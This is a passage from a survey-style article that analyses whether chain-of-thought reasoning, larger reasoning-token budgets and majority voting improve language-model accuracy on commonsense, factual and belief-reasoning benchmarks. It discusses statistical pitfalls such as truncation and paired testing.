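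Answers would also become more varied if the model were correcting some and spoiling others. The most common answer to each question can help distinguish the two explanations. If only the spread grows, that answer should not become right more often, but if the model is making real corrections, the most common answer should sometimes change from wrong to right. Picturing answers as points on a line also suits mathematics poorly, because an answer that is close but wrong gets no credit.

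The decline holds whether or not this explanation is right, but it was found for one way of using tokens. When Ghosal and colleagues used the 16,000 tokens for separate attempts and took a majority vote, accuracy rose by about 10 points over normal thinking. The word "Wait" may also cause some of the decline, because it suggests that something is wrong. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), adding the cue lowered the scores of models that the experiment had not damaged by 1.1 to 2.5 points in most cases. Wu gives an example in which a model answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, corrects itself after one "Wait", and returns to the wrong answer after the next. More often, the cue had no effect. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs kept its answer 98.9% of the time after the first "Wait".

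Ghosal and colleagues used three mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024) and models with at most 8 billion parameters. There is less evidence from other subjects. *SkillFactory* (2025) tests forced continuation on CommonsenseQA with three small trained models. Doubling the token limit and prompting for another attempt changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.3 points. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) reports a loss from repeated "Wait" prompts on FrontierScience, a science test, and modest gains in mathematics. So it is too early to assume that commonsense accuracy rises and falls in the same way.

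### Cutting reasoning off early

The opposite intervention is to stop a model partway and make it answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of reasoning. Their tasks included multiple-choice questions, numerical problems, writing search queries and choosing software tools. On average, Qwen3-4B's answer changed during reasoning in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. Reasoning can't improve an answer that never changes, so in these tasks it could have raised accuracy by at most 32 percentage points, and by less if some changes were for the worse.

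It is hard to tell during generation which change of answer will be the last. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), researchers stopped models when the models' forced answers first agreed with one another. Those answers were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the reasoning finished. Early in the reasoning, the answer also depended on how the researchers worded the request for it. So a forced answer may be a guess the model would not have settled on.

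### Tokens, truncated answers and noise

A study should report the tokens a model actually used, because forcing a model to stop reasoning may not work. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the marker that ends reasoning and found that some models kept reasoning in the answer section. With one stopping method, QwQ-32B did so in 34% of cases on average, and Qwen3-14B in about 1%. Counting only the tokens before the marker would therefore overstate how much reasoning the cut had removed. Token counts from different models may also not be comparable, because each model may split text into tokens differently. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) recounts every model's output with the same tokenizer to address this.

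Truncated answers need to be counted separately. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, point out that accuracy among finished answers is misleading, because a different set of answers finishes at each token limit. Suppose 40 of 100 answers finish under a low limit and 36 are right, while 90 finish under a higher limit and 63 are right. Accuracy among finished answers falls from 90% to 70%, even though the model gets 27 more questions right.

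Truncation usually makes thinking look worse than it is, but it can also make it look better. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking mode seemed to reduce the rate of wrong answers, which ranged from 45% to 95% depending on the system prompt. But many responses had run out of tokens before recommending anything, so they didn't count as wrong. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no responses were truncated, the rate was 85–100%, and nearly all of the apparent benefit disappeared.

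The remaining problem is noise, which comes from both the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analyzes a test of 164 programming problems on which models score about 50%. Comparing two models' overall scores reliably detects only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

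A paired test works because most questions come out the same way in both conditions. Suppose a model answers 200 questions with thinking on and off:

- It gets 116 right both times and 50 wrong both times.
- It gets 24 right only with thinking on, and 10 right only with thinking off.

Thinking raises accuracy by 7 points, from 63% to 70%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 points, so the gain could easily be chance. If we pair the scores question by question, the standard error is 2.9 points, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

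Repeated runs reduce the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but ten answers to one question are less informative than single answers to ten questions, so an analysis has to group the answers by question. According to *evalci* (2026), which cites earlier work by Miller, standard errors calculated with this grouping can be more than three times as large as those calculated without it.

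## Does reasoning before answering help on standard commonsense tests?

In 2024, reasoning before answering made almost no difference on most standard commonsense tests. Models from 2026 seem to gain more, especially on WinoGrande, but some of that gain may come from how the experiment collected answers. Researchers have run many models on tests such as CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande both with and without reasoning, so the results can show the effect of the first few hundred tokens. The Com² comparison can't show this because every model in it wrote a chain of thought.

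### The 2024 comparison

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) first reviewed published results. Of 4,642 papers from three conferences, 110 compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, giving 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all other categories combined, average accuracy was 56.1% without a chain and 56.8% with one. Sprague and colleagues did not count this small difference as an advantage, because a chain uses more computation and a fair test would give direct answering the same amount.

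They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. None of the models was a reasoning model in the current sense. The prompt told the model either to think step by step or to answer immediately.

| Kind of test | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic (mostly formal logic) | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
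| "Soft" reasoning (long stories, law-school admission questions) | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The commonsense figure is an average over five tests that behave differently. The averages below were recalculated from the scores of the individual models.

| Test | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 68.7 | 73.0 | +4.3 | 11 of 14 |
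| WinoGrande | 71.8 | 74.1 | +2.3 | 10 of 14 |
| PIQA | 86.4 | 86.4 | +0.1 | 8 of 14 |
| SocialIQA | 68.2 | 66.9 | −1.3 | 4 of 14 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.2 | 77.9 | −1.3 | 4 of 14 |

Without StrategyQA, the average gain disappears. We would expect reasoning to help on StrategyQA because its questions take several unstated steps to answer, but most of the gain came from weaker models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had the highest direct scores and did 1 to 2 points worse when they reasoned first. Llama 2 7B got only 31.2% when answering directly, although guessing gets about 50% on this yes-or-no test. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, and if so, some of its 8-point gain came from answering in the right format more often.

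The losses on CommonsenseQA are weak evidence that reasoning hurts performance, because they depend on the prompt. Sprague and colleagues also tested ten of the models with worked examples in the prompt. A chain of thought raised those ten models' scores by an average of 0.8 points with the examples, but lowered them by 1.7 without.

MuSR, a set of long stories that Sprague and colleagues count as soft reasoning, provides better evidence that the number of steps matters. In its murder mysteries, the model must work out from everyday facts who had a motive, the means and an opportunity. GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose from 70.8% to 87.6% with a chain of thought. Another MuSR task asks where a character will look for an object, much like the belief stories in ToMi. GPT-4o's accuracy on that task rose from 45.3% to 67.6%, and the average gain was 8.5 points. But on the third task, assigning people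 to teams, the average fell by 2.6 points, so many steps do not guarantee a gain.

### The equals sign

MMLU is a large collection of exam questions in subjects from law to physics. Sprague and colleagues divided its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought. On the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate as answers with chain of thought.

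An equals sign is a crude but sensible marker of calculation. Users can't rely on it to predict which questions will benefit from reasoning, since it often appears only in the model's output. Among questions where no equals sign appeared, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when chain-of-thought reasoning would help.

One experiment separated planning from execution to find out why reasoning before answering helps so much with calculation. On grade-school word problems, a model first wrote its plan as a short Python program, then either answered immediately or worked through the program step by step. In a third condition, a Python interpreter ran the program. On many of the datasets, having a plan accounted for less than half of the gain over direct answering, and strong performance required working through the steps. Using the interpreter usually produced even better results.

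A chain of thought therefore helps mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, such as the carries in long multiplication. Choosing between a tin can and a trash bag to make a pillow involves no intermediate results to track. StrategyQA falls in between because its questions take several steps but each step is easy, which is consistent with the small gains there.

### Models trained to reason

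Prompting a model to reason step by step is a weaker intervention than training it to reason. The largest controlled comparison for newer models is by Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*. They ran 480,927 evaluations on ten multiple-choice datasets with about 4,300 questions, using 27 combinations of model and reasoning setting. A step-by-step prompt added 4.4 points for eight models not otherwise set to reason. It made no measurable difference for four models that were already reasoning.

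They also tested models with built-in reasoning on and off, but some models are hard to stop from reasoning. GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when set not to reason, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has no setting that suppresses reasoning. Among the models tested both ways, the logs confirmed zero reasoning tokens in the "off" condition for only two.

| Reasoning budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
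|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 68.1 |
| Low (1,024 tokens) | 73.4 | 68.1 |
| Medium (8,192 tokens) | 73.9 | 70.2 |

The same change, from no reasoning to a medium budget, raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1. Preet and colleagues suggest that some models may already do much of this reasoning internally when they answer directly, but they can't confirm this because they only have token counts and answers.

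Raising the reasoning budget eightfold, from low to medium, added 0.5 to 2.1 points across four models. At the medium setting, the models used an average of only 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens, or 7% to 20% of their allowance, so most of the extra budget went unused. Preet and colleagues conclude that turning reasoning on matters much more than enlarging the budget. That is clearly true of GPT-5.4, but Claude Sonnet 4's entire gain came from the larger budget. At the low setting, it used 406 reasoning tokens per question and scored exactly the same as it had without reasoning.

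These figures are weak evidence about common sense, since most of the datasets cover subjects such as medicine, physics and industrial sensors. OpenBookQA comes closest to a commonsense test. Its questions combine elementary science with common knowledge, for example by asking whether a suit of armor conducts electricity. Preet and colleagues report an average accuracy of 83.4% on it across all configurations, but no separate scores with reasoning on and off. GPT-5.4 got about 554 more questions right across all the datasets with reasoning on. If its accuracy on OpenBookQA's 500 questions had risen from 83.4% to 100%, that would account for only 83 of the 554.

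### Thinking on and off in 2026

The most recent scores on commonsense tests come from Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*. They mainly study decision models, which choose among listed options in a single pass without writing any text. For comparison, they also tested ordinary language models, three of them with thinking mode both on and off. They used 200 questions from each test. Each cell gives accuracy with thinking off, then on.

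| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0, 78.5 | 84.5, 90.5 | 75.0, 85.5 |
| HellaSwag | 72.5, 79.5 | 89.0, 89.5 | 80.5, 87.0 |
| WinoGrande | 56.0, 80.5 | 73.5, 92.5 | 68.5, 91.0 |

With 200 questions, a score of 85% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way. If we treat the two scores in a cell as independent, the margin for their difference is between 6 and 9 points. Of the nine gains, only the three on WinoGrande (19 to 24.5 points) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 10.5-point gain on CommonsenseQA are far outside that margin.

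Pairing the answers question by question would probably narrow these margins, but the overall scores don't show how many answers changed in each direction. All nine differences are positive, though, so thinking probably helps somewhat on the first two tests as well.

WinoGrande may benefit most because its questions often require a comparison. In the earlier example of Robert and Samuel, a model has to work out who woke later and what that implies. Association alone doesn't help much, because changing one word reverses the answer.

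The gains are large partly because the scores without thinking are low. Qwen3.8-27B got 73.5% on WinoGrande without thinking in 2026, while GPT-4o got 86.5% by answering directly in 2024. On CommonsenseQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 75.0% without thinking, which is no better than Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, did by answering directly. The question samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain these low scores.

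The answer format may explain part of the gain on WinoGrande. Duan and colleagues required each language model to write its choice, a confidence level and a probability for every option in a strict data format, and they counted invalid responses as wrong. With thinking off, the model had to do this without any preparation. Answer handling also affected scores in ReasonLab, where a prompting method that had models write practice questions first scored 53.0% when the program read the last answer in the response and 22.5% when it read the first. Testing the non-thinking models with a plain one-letter answer would show how much of the gain comes from reasoning.

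### High scores without written reasoning

Duan and colleagues also trained two decision models of their own, starting from Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B. They let each model reason, recorded the probabilities it gave the options at the end, and trained it to produce those probabilities immediately. The trained version writes no reasoning at all. These are the results for the 27-billion-parameter model:

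| Test | Thinking off | Trained to answer in one pass | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 84.5 | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| HellaSwag | 89.0 | 93.5 | 89.5 |
| WinoGrande | 73.5 | 83.5 | 92.5 |

On CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, the one-pass version did at least as well as the original model with thinking on. On WinoGrande it recovered only 10 of the 19 points that thinking had added. The smaller model shows the same pattern, recovering 14.5 of 24.5 points on WinoGrande. So a single pass seems to be enough to get the benefit of thinking on the first two tests, but on WinoGrande, as in arithmetic, the written steps still add something.

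The one-pass versions also avoid the demanding answer format, so their advantage over thinking-off models reflects both training and format. Still, their scores show that a model can do well on CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag without generating any reasoning tokens.

A stronger model may not need the written steps on WinoGrande either. Jev, a commercial decision model, scored 89.0% on CommonsenseQA, 93.5% on HellaSwag and 89.5% on WinoGrande. Its average of 90.7% was almost the same as the highest average among the 25 configurations, 90.8% for Qwen3.8-27B with thinking on. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna averaged 90.5% with reasoning set to none. However, GPT-5's behavior in ReasonLab is a reason to check the token logs before relying on that setting.

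### Can these tests still show a gain?

Scores on CommonsenseQA have barely moved in two years even though models have become much better, so the test is probably near its ceiling. GPT-4o got 87.3% by answering directly in 2024, and GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol both got 86.5% in 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the direct score rose from 55.0% for GPT-4o to 83.5% for GPT-6-Sol. The best configuration in the 2026 comparison reached 91.0% on CommonsenseQA, slightly above the human score of 89%.

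Flawed items of the kind mentioned earlier, such as those with several equally correct options, are a likely reason.

On such items, careful reasoning can even make a model less likely to match the answer key. Take an invented item in CommonsenseQA's format: "Where would you look for milk in the morning?" The options are refrigerator, doorstep, supermarket, cow and bowl. The intended answer is "refrigerator", and a model that goes by the most common association will choose it. A model that reasons at length may treat "in the morning" as a clue, connect it with early milk deliveries, and choose "doorstep", which is a reasonable answer but would be marked wrong.

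Suppose that 20 of 200 questions are like this, and that a model answers all 200 with thinking off and on:

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Sound questions | 160 of 180 right | 168 of 180 right |
| Disputable questions | 16 of 20 match the key | 10 of 20 match the key |
| Reported score | 88% | 89% |

Thinking raised accuracy on the sound questions by 4.4 points, but the reported gain is 1 point. With a few more disputable questions, the reported score could fall even though the model got better at the sound ones. Nobody has shown that this explains the small losses on CommonsenseQA in 2024. Someone could test it by having several people answer each question independently, then comparing the effect of thinking on questions where they agree and questions where they don't.

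Small tests can also miss gains when a model already scores near the ceiling. If GPT-6-Sol could rise from 86.5% to at most about 91%, a realistic gain from thinking might be 3 points. If thinking changes whether the answer is right on 10% of questions, a test would need roughly 860 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, over four times as many as Duan and colleagues used.

These tests are also old enough that models may have seen the answers in training. Such contamination would tend to raise scores for direct answers, since a model can recall an answer without reasoning, and leave less room for reasoning to improve them. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address contamination beyond using a variety of models and datasets.

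Some gains were small even though scores had room to rise. With thinking, Qwen3.8-27B improved by only half a point on HellaSwag, from 89.0% to 89.5%, while GPT-6-Luna reached 95.5% and Qwen3.8-27B's own one-pass version reached 93.5%. With a sample of 200, the true gain could still be several points, but it is very unlikely to be as large as the gain on WinoGrande.

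## Once a model is reasoning, does a larger token budget help?

Once a model is reasoning, a larger token budget usually helps little, except on problems with many dependent steps. In ReasonLab, for example, an eightfold increase added about 2 points at most. The evidence closest to common sense comes from factual questions, questions about other people's beliefs, and planning tasks. Users can also put extra tokens toward several separate answers instead of one longer chain. Taking the majority answer helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong.

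### Factual questions

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of questions they had to answer from memory. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric has questions like those people type into a search engine. FRAMES questions combine several facts. For example, to name the Pink Floyd album released in the year Picasso died, a model has to recall the year (1973) and then the album (*The Dark Side of the Moon*). That makes FRAMES the most similar of the three to commonsense questions with unstated steps.

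Zhao and colleagues lengthened the reasoning by raising the effort level or the token budget. For open models, they inserted "Wait" up to 12 times.

| Model | Change in reasoning | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, all three tests | Over 8 times the tokens | Almost none |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | Low to medium effort | 3 to 5 points |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | Medium to high effort, more than twice the tokens | None |
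| Claude Sonnet 4 | Nearly 3 times the tokens | Less than 2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, SimpleQA | Budget of 256 to 1,024 tokens | Over 6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, SimpleQA | Budget of 1,024 to 2,048 tokens | None |

The Gemini models gained from larger budgets because the smallest ones cut them off before they finished. Wu found the same effect in mathematics. Once the budget was large enough for the models to finish, doubling it again produced no further gain.

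Longer reasoning did change how often the models gave wrong answers, but in gpt-oss-20b and Grok-3 mini this was mostly because it changed how often they declined to answer. The prompt told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure, and Zhao and colleagues counted wrong answers as hallucinations, but not refusals. With over eight times the tokens, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated on 25% more of the SimpleQA questions. In 95% of the new cases, it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini's hallucination rate fell by 4.4 points at high effort. Of the wrong answers it avoided, 93% became "I don't know" and 7% became correct.

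Zhao and colleagues attribute some of the new errors to confirmation bias. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a man had "maybe" received an honor in 2005, then made up supporting details and expressed fair confidence in the date. The wrong answer also first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence of confirmation bias than it looks, because if the high-effort reasoning was eight times as long, the wrong answer appeared after about three times as many tokens as at low effort.

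They also prove a limit on what extra computation can do. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and the trained model contains I bits of information about which one is right. Then any method that only runs the model for longer, or more often, is wrong with a probability of at least:

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

With 1,024 possible answers, log₂ m is 10. A model with no information about the answer must be wrong at least 90% of the time, and a model with 4 bits of information must be wrong at least 50% of the time. The formula doesn't include the number of tokens, because everything the model writes comes from the question and the model's fixed weights.

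This limit probably matters less for common sense. The proof assumes arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that can't be worked out from anything else the model has learned. But many things a model has learned about cans and pillows imply that a tin can makes a poor pillow. On questions like that, the model usually has the information it needs, and reasoning may help the model use it.

### Thinking on and off for the same questions

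The same models gained much more when Zhao and colleagues turned thinking on at a low setting. Each cell gives accuracy with thinking off (minimal effort for GPT-5), then on.

| Model | SimpleQA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1, 41.4 | 14.6, 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0, 22.1 | 22.0, 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6, 22.4 | 16.9, 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0, 25.9 | 50.4, 52.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0, 3.4 | 8.6, 18.3 |

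These gains took fewer than 750 reasoning tokens per question on average. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4, which again gained little, the models improved more on FRAMES than on SimpleQA. That makes sense if a few hundred tokens are enough to recall two or three facts and combine them.

GPT-5 gained 50 points on FRAMES partly by answering more questions. At minimal effort it declined 75% of them and got only 10% wrong, so at least 40 of the 50 points came from questions it had declined. It might have got some of these right if the prompt had required an answer. But GPT-5 mini, whose prompt didn't tell it to decline when unsure, got more than twice as many questions right with thinking on as with it off, despite attempting slightly fewer. So reasoning improved the answers themselves in at least that model.

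In another experiment, GPT-5 mini answered 200 hard research questions with and without a search tool. With search, raising its effort increased accuracy from 41% to 53% and halved the rate of wrong answers. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination rate by over 10 percentage points. The result with search doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because a model that works longer can also find more documents.

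### Tasks with many steps

Larger budgets can still help when the problem itself is long. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logic problems about what is in front of or behind what. On smaller problems, low effort already gave 97.7% accuracy, so there was little left to gain. The largest problems gave a different result:

| Effort | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy on equivalent versions |
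|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64.5 | 3,623 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 85.0 | 10,230 | 61.5 |
| High | 94.0 | 15,130 | 65.0 |

The last column is for logically equivalent versions of the same problems. On these, GPT-5.4 used about 18 times as many tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy rose by only 12 points. A large budget helped much less on these versions than on the original long problems.

The benefit of a larger budget also depends on the subject. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compares effort levels across several model families and reports that performance on competition mathematics still improved at very high effort. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on recall, the gain per extra token fell to almost nothing. Maximum effort sometimes lowered accuracy, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond.

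In *CLASHarness* (2026), models carried out tasks on a computer, with a limit of 20 steps. Raising effort from low to high improved five of ten models, left four unchanged and harmed one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because repetitive reasoning used up its steps. Across the ten models, those that used more reasoning tokens tended to have lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.70. That correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show how raising the effort affects a given model.

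*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on tasks that are easy for people. It tested 18 current models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images, which caused 73% of the wrong answers. A model that misreads a picture can't correct the mistake just by reasoning from its misreading. Only 16 of the prompts test commonsense and physical reasoning, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether extra reasoning helps with those questions.

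### Questions about other people's beliefs

Belief stories require more steps than pure recall questions, so they should benefit more from reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three such tests. ToMBench covers beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. ToMATO covers what the speakers in a conversation think or feel. HiToM covers nested beliefs, up to four levels deep, and some of its stories include characters who deceive others.

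One HiToM story, slightly shortened, goes like this:

1. Sophia, Jacob, Lily, Lucas and Alexander are in a bathroom, and there is a green pepper in a blue suitcase.
2. Sophia moves the pepper to a blue bottle and leaves.
3. Jacob leaves.
4. Lily moves the pepper to a green pantry and leaves.
5. Lucas leaves.
6. Alexander moves the pepper back to the blue suitcase and leaves.

A third-level question about this story would be "Where does Alexander think Lily thinks Jacob thinks the pepper is?" Jacob left while the pepper was in the blue bottle. Lily was still in the room, so she knows that he last saw it there. Alexander was there too, so he knows what Lily saw. The answer is the blue bottle, although the pepper is really in the suitcase and Lily believes it is in the pantry.

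If everyone sees everything until they leave, and nobody lies, the answer is wherever the pepper was when the first of the named people left. A model that finds this rule needs only a short chain of reasoning. Working out every person's view at every level takes a much longer one, and each extra step is another chance for a mistake.

On HiToM, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. That drop is too large to be chance on a test with about 1,200 questions. Effort made almost no difference on ToMATO or ToMBench. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning is harmful when the task is complex. However, the HiToM scores cover the whole test, including simple questions about where the object is, so they don't show that the harm was concentrated in the most deeply nested questions.

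The output limit may explain the drop. Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens at a typical four characters per token. Many of these responses may have hit the cap before giving an answer. If the cap also applied to o3, whose hidden reasoning counts as output, higher effort would have truncated more responses.

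Truncation would also explain a result from Gong and colleagues. Qwen3-8B scored 48.1% on HiToM with unrestricted thinking and 55.8% with thinking off, but 70.6% when they stopped its reasoning after at most 1,500 tokens and made it answer. They interpret this as evidence that moderate reasoning is better than long reasoning. But stopping the model early also guarantees that it gives an answer. Counting the responses that lacked a final answer would distinguish the two explanations.

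In either case, some reasoning clearly helped with nested beliefs. Qwen3-8B gained about 15 points over answering directly when it could reason for up to 1,500 tokens. A step-by-step prompt raised Qwen3-32B from 52.5% to 64.7% with its thinking mode off. (Elsewhere in the study the same model scored 58.6% without thinking, so differences of a few points may come from the set-up.)

Gong and colleagues also removed HiToM's answer options, which can number up to 15. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 54.9% to 69.1%, while Qwen3-8B with thinking off got worse. In the reasoning they read, models given options often looked for reasons to choose one instead of following the story. This could be a real weakness, but going through 15 options also uses tokens, so the token cap may have contributed here too.

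### Right answers that later reasoning loses

A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. To measure how often this happens, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, split each finished chain of thought at its line breaks. After each piece, they inserted a phrase that made the model answer immediately. If any forced answer was right but the final answer was wrong, they counted the case as harmful overthinking. If the final answer was still right, they called the remaining text verbose, or wasteful but harmless.

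They ran two models on text-only questions:

| Test | Model | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopping at the first right answer | Right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (multiple choice) | Qwen3 | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | InternS1 | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| AIME 2025 (free-form) | Qwen3 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2025 (free-form) | InternS1 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

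Stopping a model at its first right answer requires the answer key, so the large apparent improvement depends on information the model doesn't have. The resulting score equals the full-reasoning score plus the share of questions on which the model reached a right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. The higher score therefore isn't separate evidence that further reasoning does harm.

Some of the "lost" answers were probably lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so five independent random guesses include the right one 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). Qwen3's reasoning on GPQA had about 126 pieces on average, which gives a model that keeps switching answers many chances to land on the right option without a good reason.

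Caldarella and colleagues reply that random switching should then be more common in multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier. They found it less common there in both their text-only and multimodal tests. But the text-only test compares competition mathematics with graduate-level science, so the subject may matter more than the format. Asking the same questions in both formats would be a better test.

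Their multimodal results come from different models, which answered questions about images. The rate of harmful overthinking was 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for free-form ones. Most of the errors came from misreading the image or from faulty logic, and few came from arithmetic. In one example, a model looked at a food web and correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared. It then changed its answer to herring, although it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase.

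A practical stopping rule, which ended the image models' reasoning once their forced answer had stayed the same for five steps, cut the reasoning's length by about half but lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping early keeps models from losing some right answers, but it also keeps them from correcting wrong ones. Corrections were evidently common on GPQA, since full reasoning beat no reasoning by 19 and 27 points despite the losses. Caldarella and colleagues didn't test commonsense reasoning, where the balance could be different.

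### The arithmetic of majority voting

Suppose a question has two options and a model answers it five times, each time with the same chance p of being right. The majority is right if at least three answers are, which has a probability of:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6, the chances that exactly three, four or five of the five answers are right are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, for a total of 68%. For p = 0.4, the total is 32%. A perfect selector fails only if all five answers are wrong, so with p = 0.4 its chance of success is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

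| Chance that one answer is right | Vote among 5 | Vote among 25 | Perfect selector with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 92% |

Voting reinforces whichever answer the model already tends to give. If the model answers half the questions on a test correctly 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, the gains and losses from voting cancel and the overall score stays at 50%. The middle row also shows that a perfect selector's score is a poor measure of ability when there are few options, because random guessing between two options would score 97%.

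Accuracy can rise with a few votes and then fall with many, a pattern that *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports from earlier work. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 45% chance on the other half. Its average accuracy is 62.5% with one answer and 67% with a majority vote among five, because accuracy on the easier half improves quickly. With 101 votes, accuracy is almost perfect on the easier half but only about 16% on the harder half, so the average falls to 58%.

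With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. If a model chooses it 40% of the time and splits its errors evenly among four other options, the right answer will usually win. If the model instead chooses one wrong option 45% of the time, more votes make that option more likely to win. On a commonsense question, a shortcut could lead the model to favor a wrong option in this way.

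Reasoning can make a model's errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning on five benchmarks. When two answers to the same question were both wrong, they were more likely to match if the model had reasoned. Voting among eight samples appeared to help the versions without reasoning about three times as much as those with it. But the reasoning versions were wrong less often, so voting had fewer errors to correct. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't reliably improve on a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset.

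### What voting adds in practice

Wang and colleagues made the first measurements on commonsense tests in 2022, with models that are now far out of date. Besides PaLM, whose results are described earlier, they tested three models on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Each cell gives accuracy with one chain of thought, then with a vote among 40.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge |
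|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 51.4, 55.7 | 53.3, 54.9 | 42.9, 49.5 |
| LaMDA-137B | 57.9, 63.1 | 65.4, 67.8 | 55.1, 59.8 |
| GPT-3 (newer version) | 79.0, 81.5 | 73.4, 79.8 | 83.6, 87.5 |

Voting helped in every case, by 2 to 7 points. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, models that started further above chance usually gained more, as expected. UL2-20B, which started barely above chance, gained only 1.6 points, while the newer GPT-3 gained 6.4. The older GPT-3 was an exception, gaining 5 points from a starting score of 56.7%. A model with an average near 50% can still gain from voting because it may usually get many of the individual questions right.

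On factual questions, Zhao and colleagues found that voting did as little for accuracy as longer reasoning. Fifteen samples left o3-mini's accuracy unchanged and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's on SimpleQA by only 4 points. Unlike longer reasoning, voting reduced hallucinations in all five models they tested, for example by 8 points in GPT-5 mini. Most of the reduction came from the models declining to answer more often, which is useful when a wrong answer is worse than none. If a model says "I don't know" in several samples and gives a different wrong name in each of the others, "I don't know" wins the vote.

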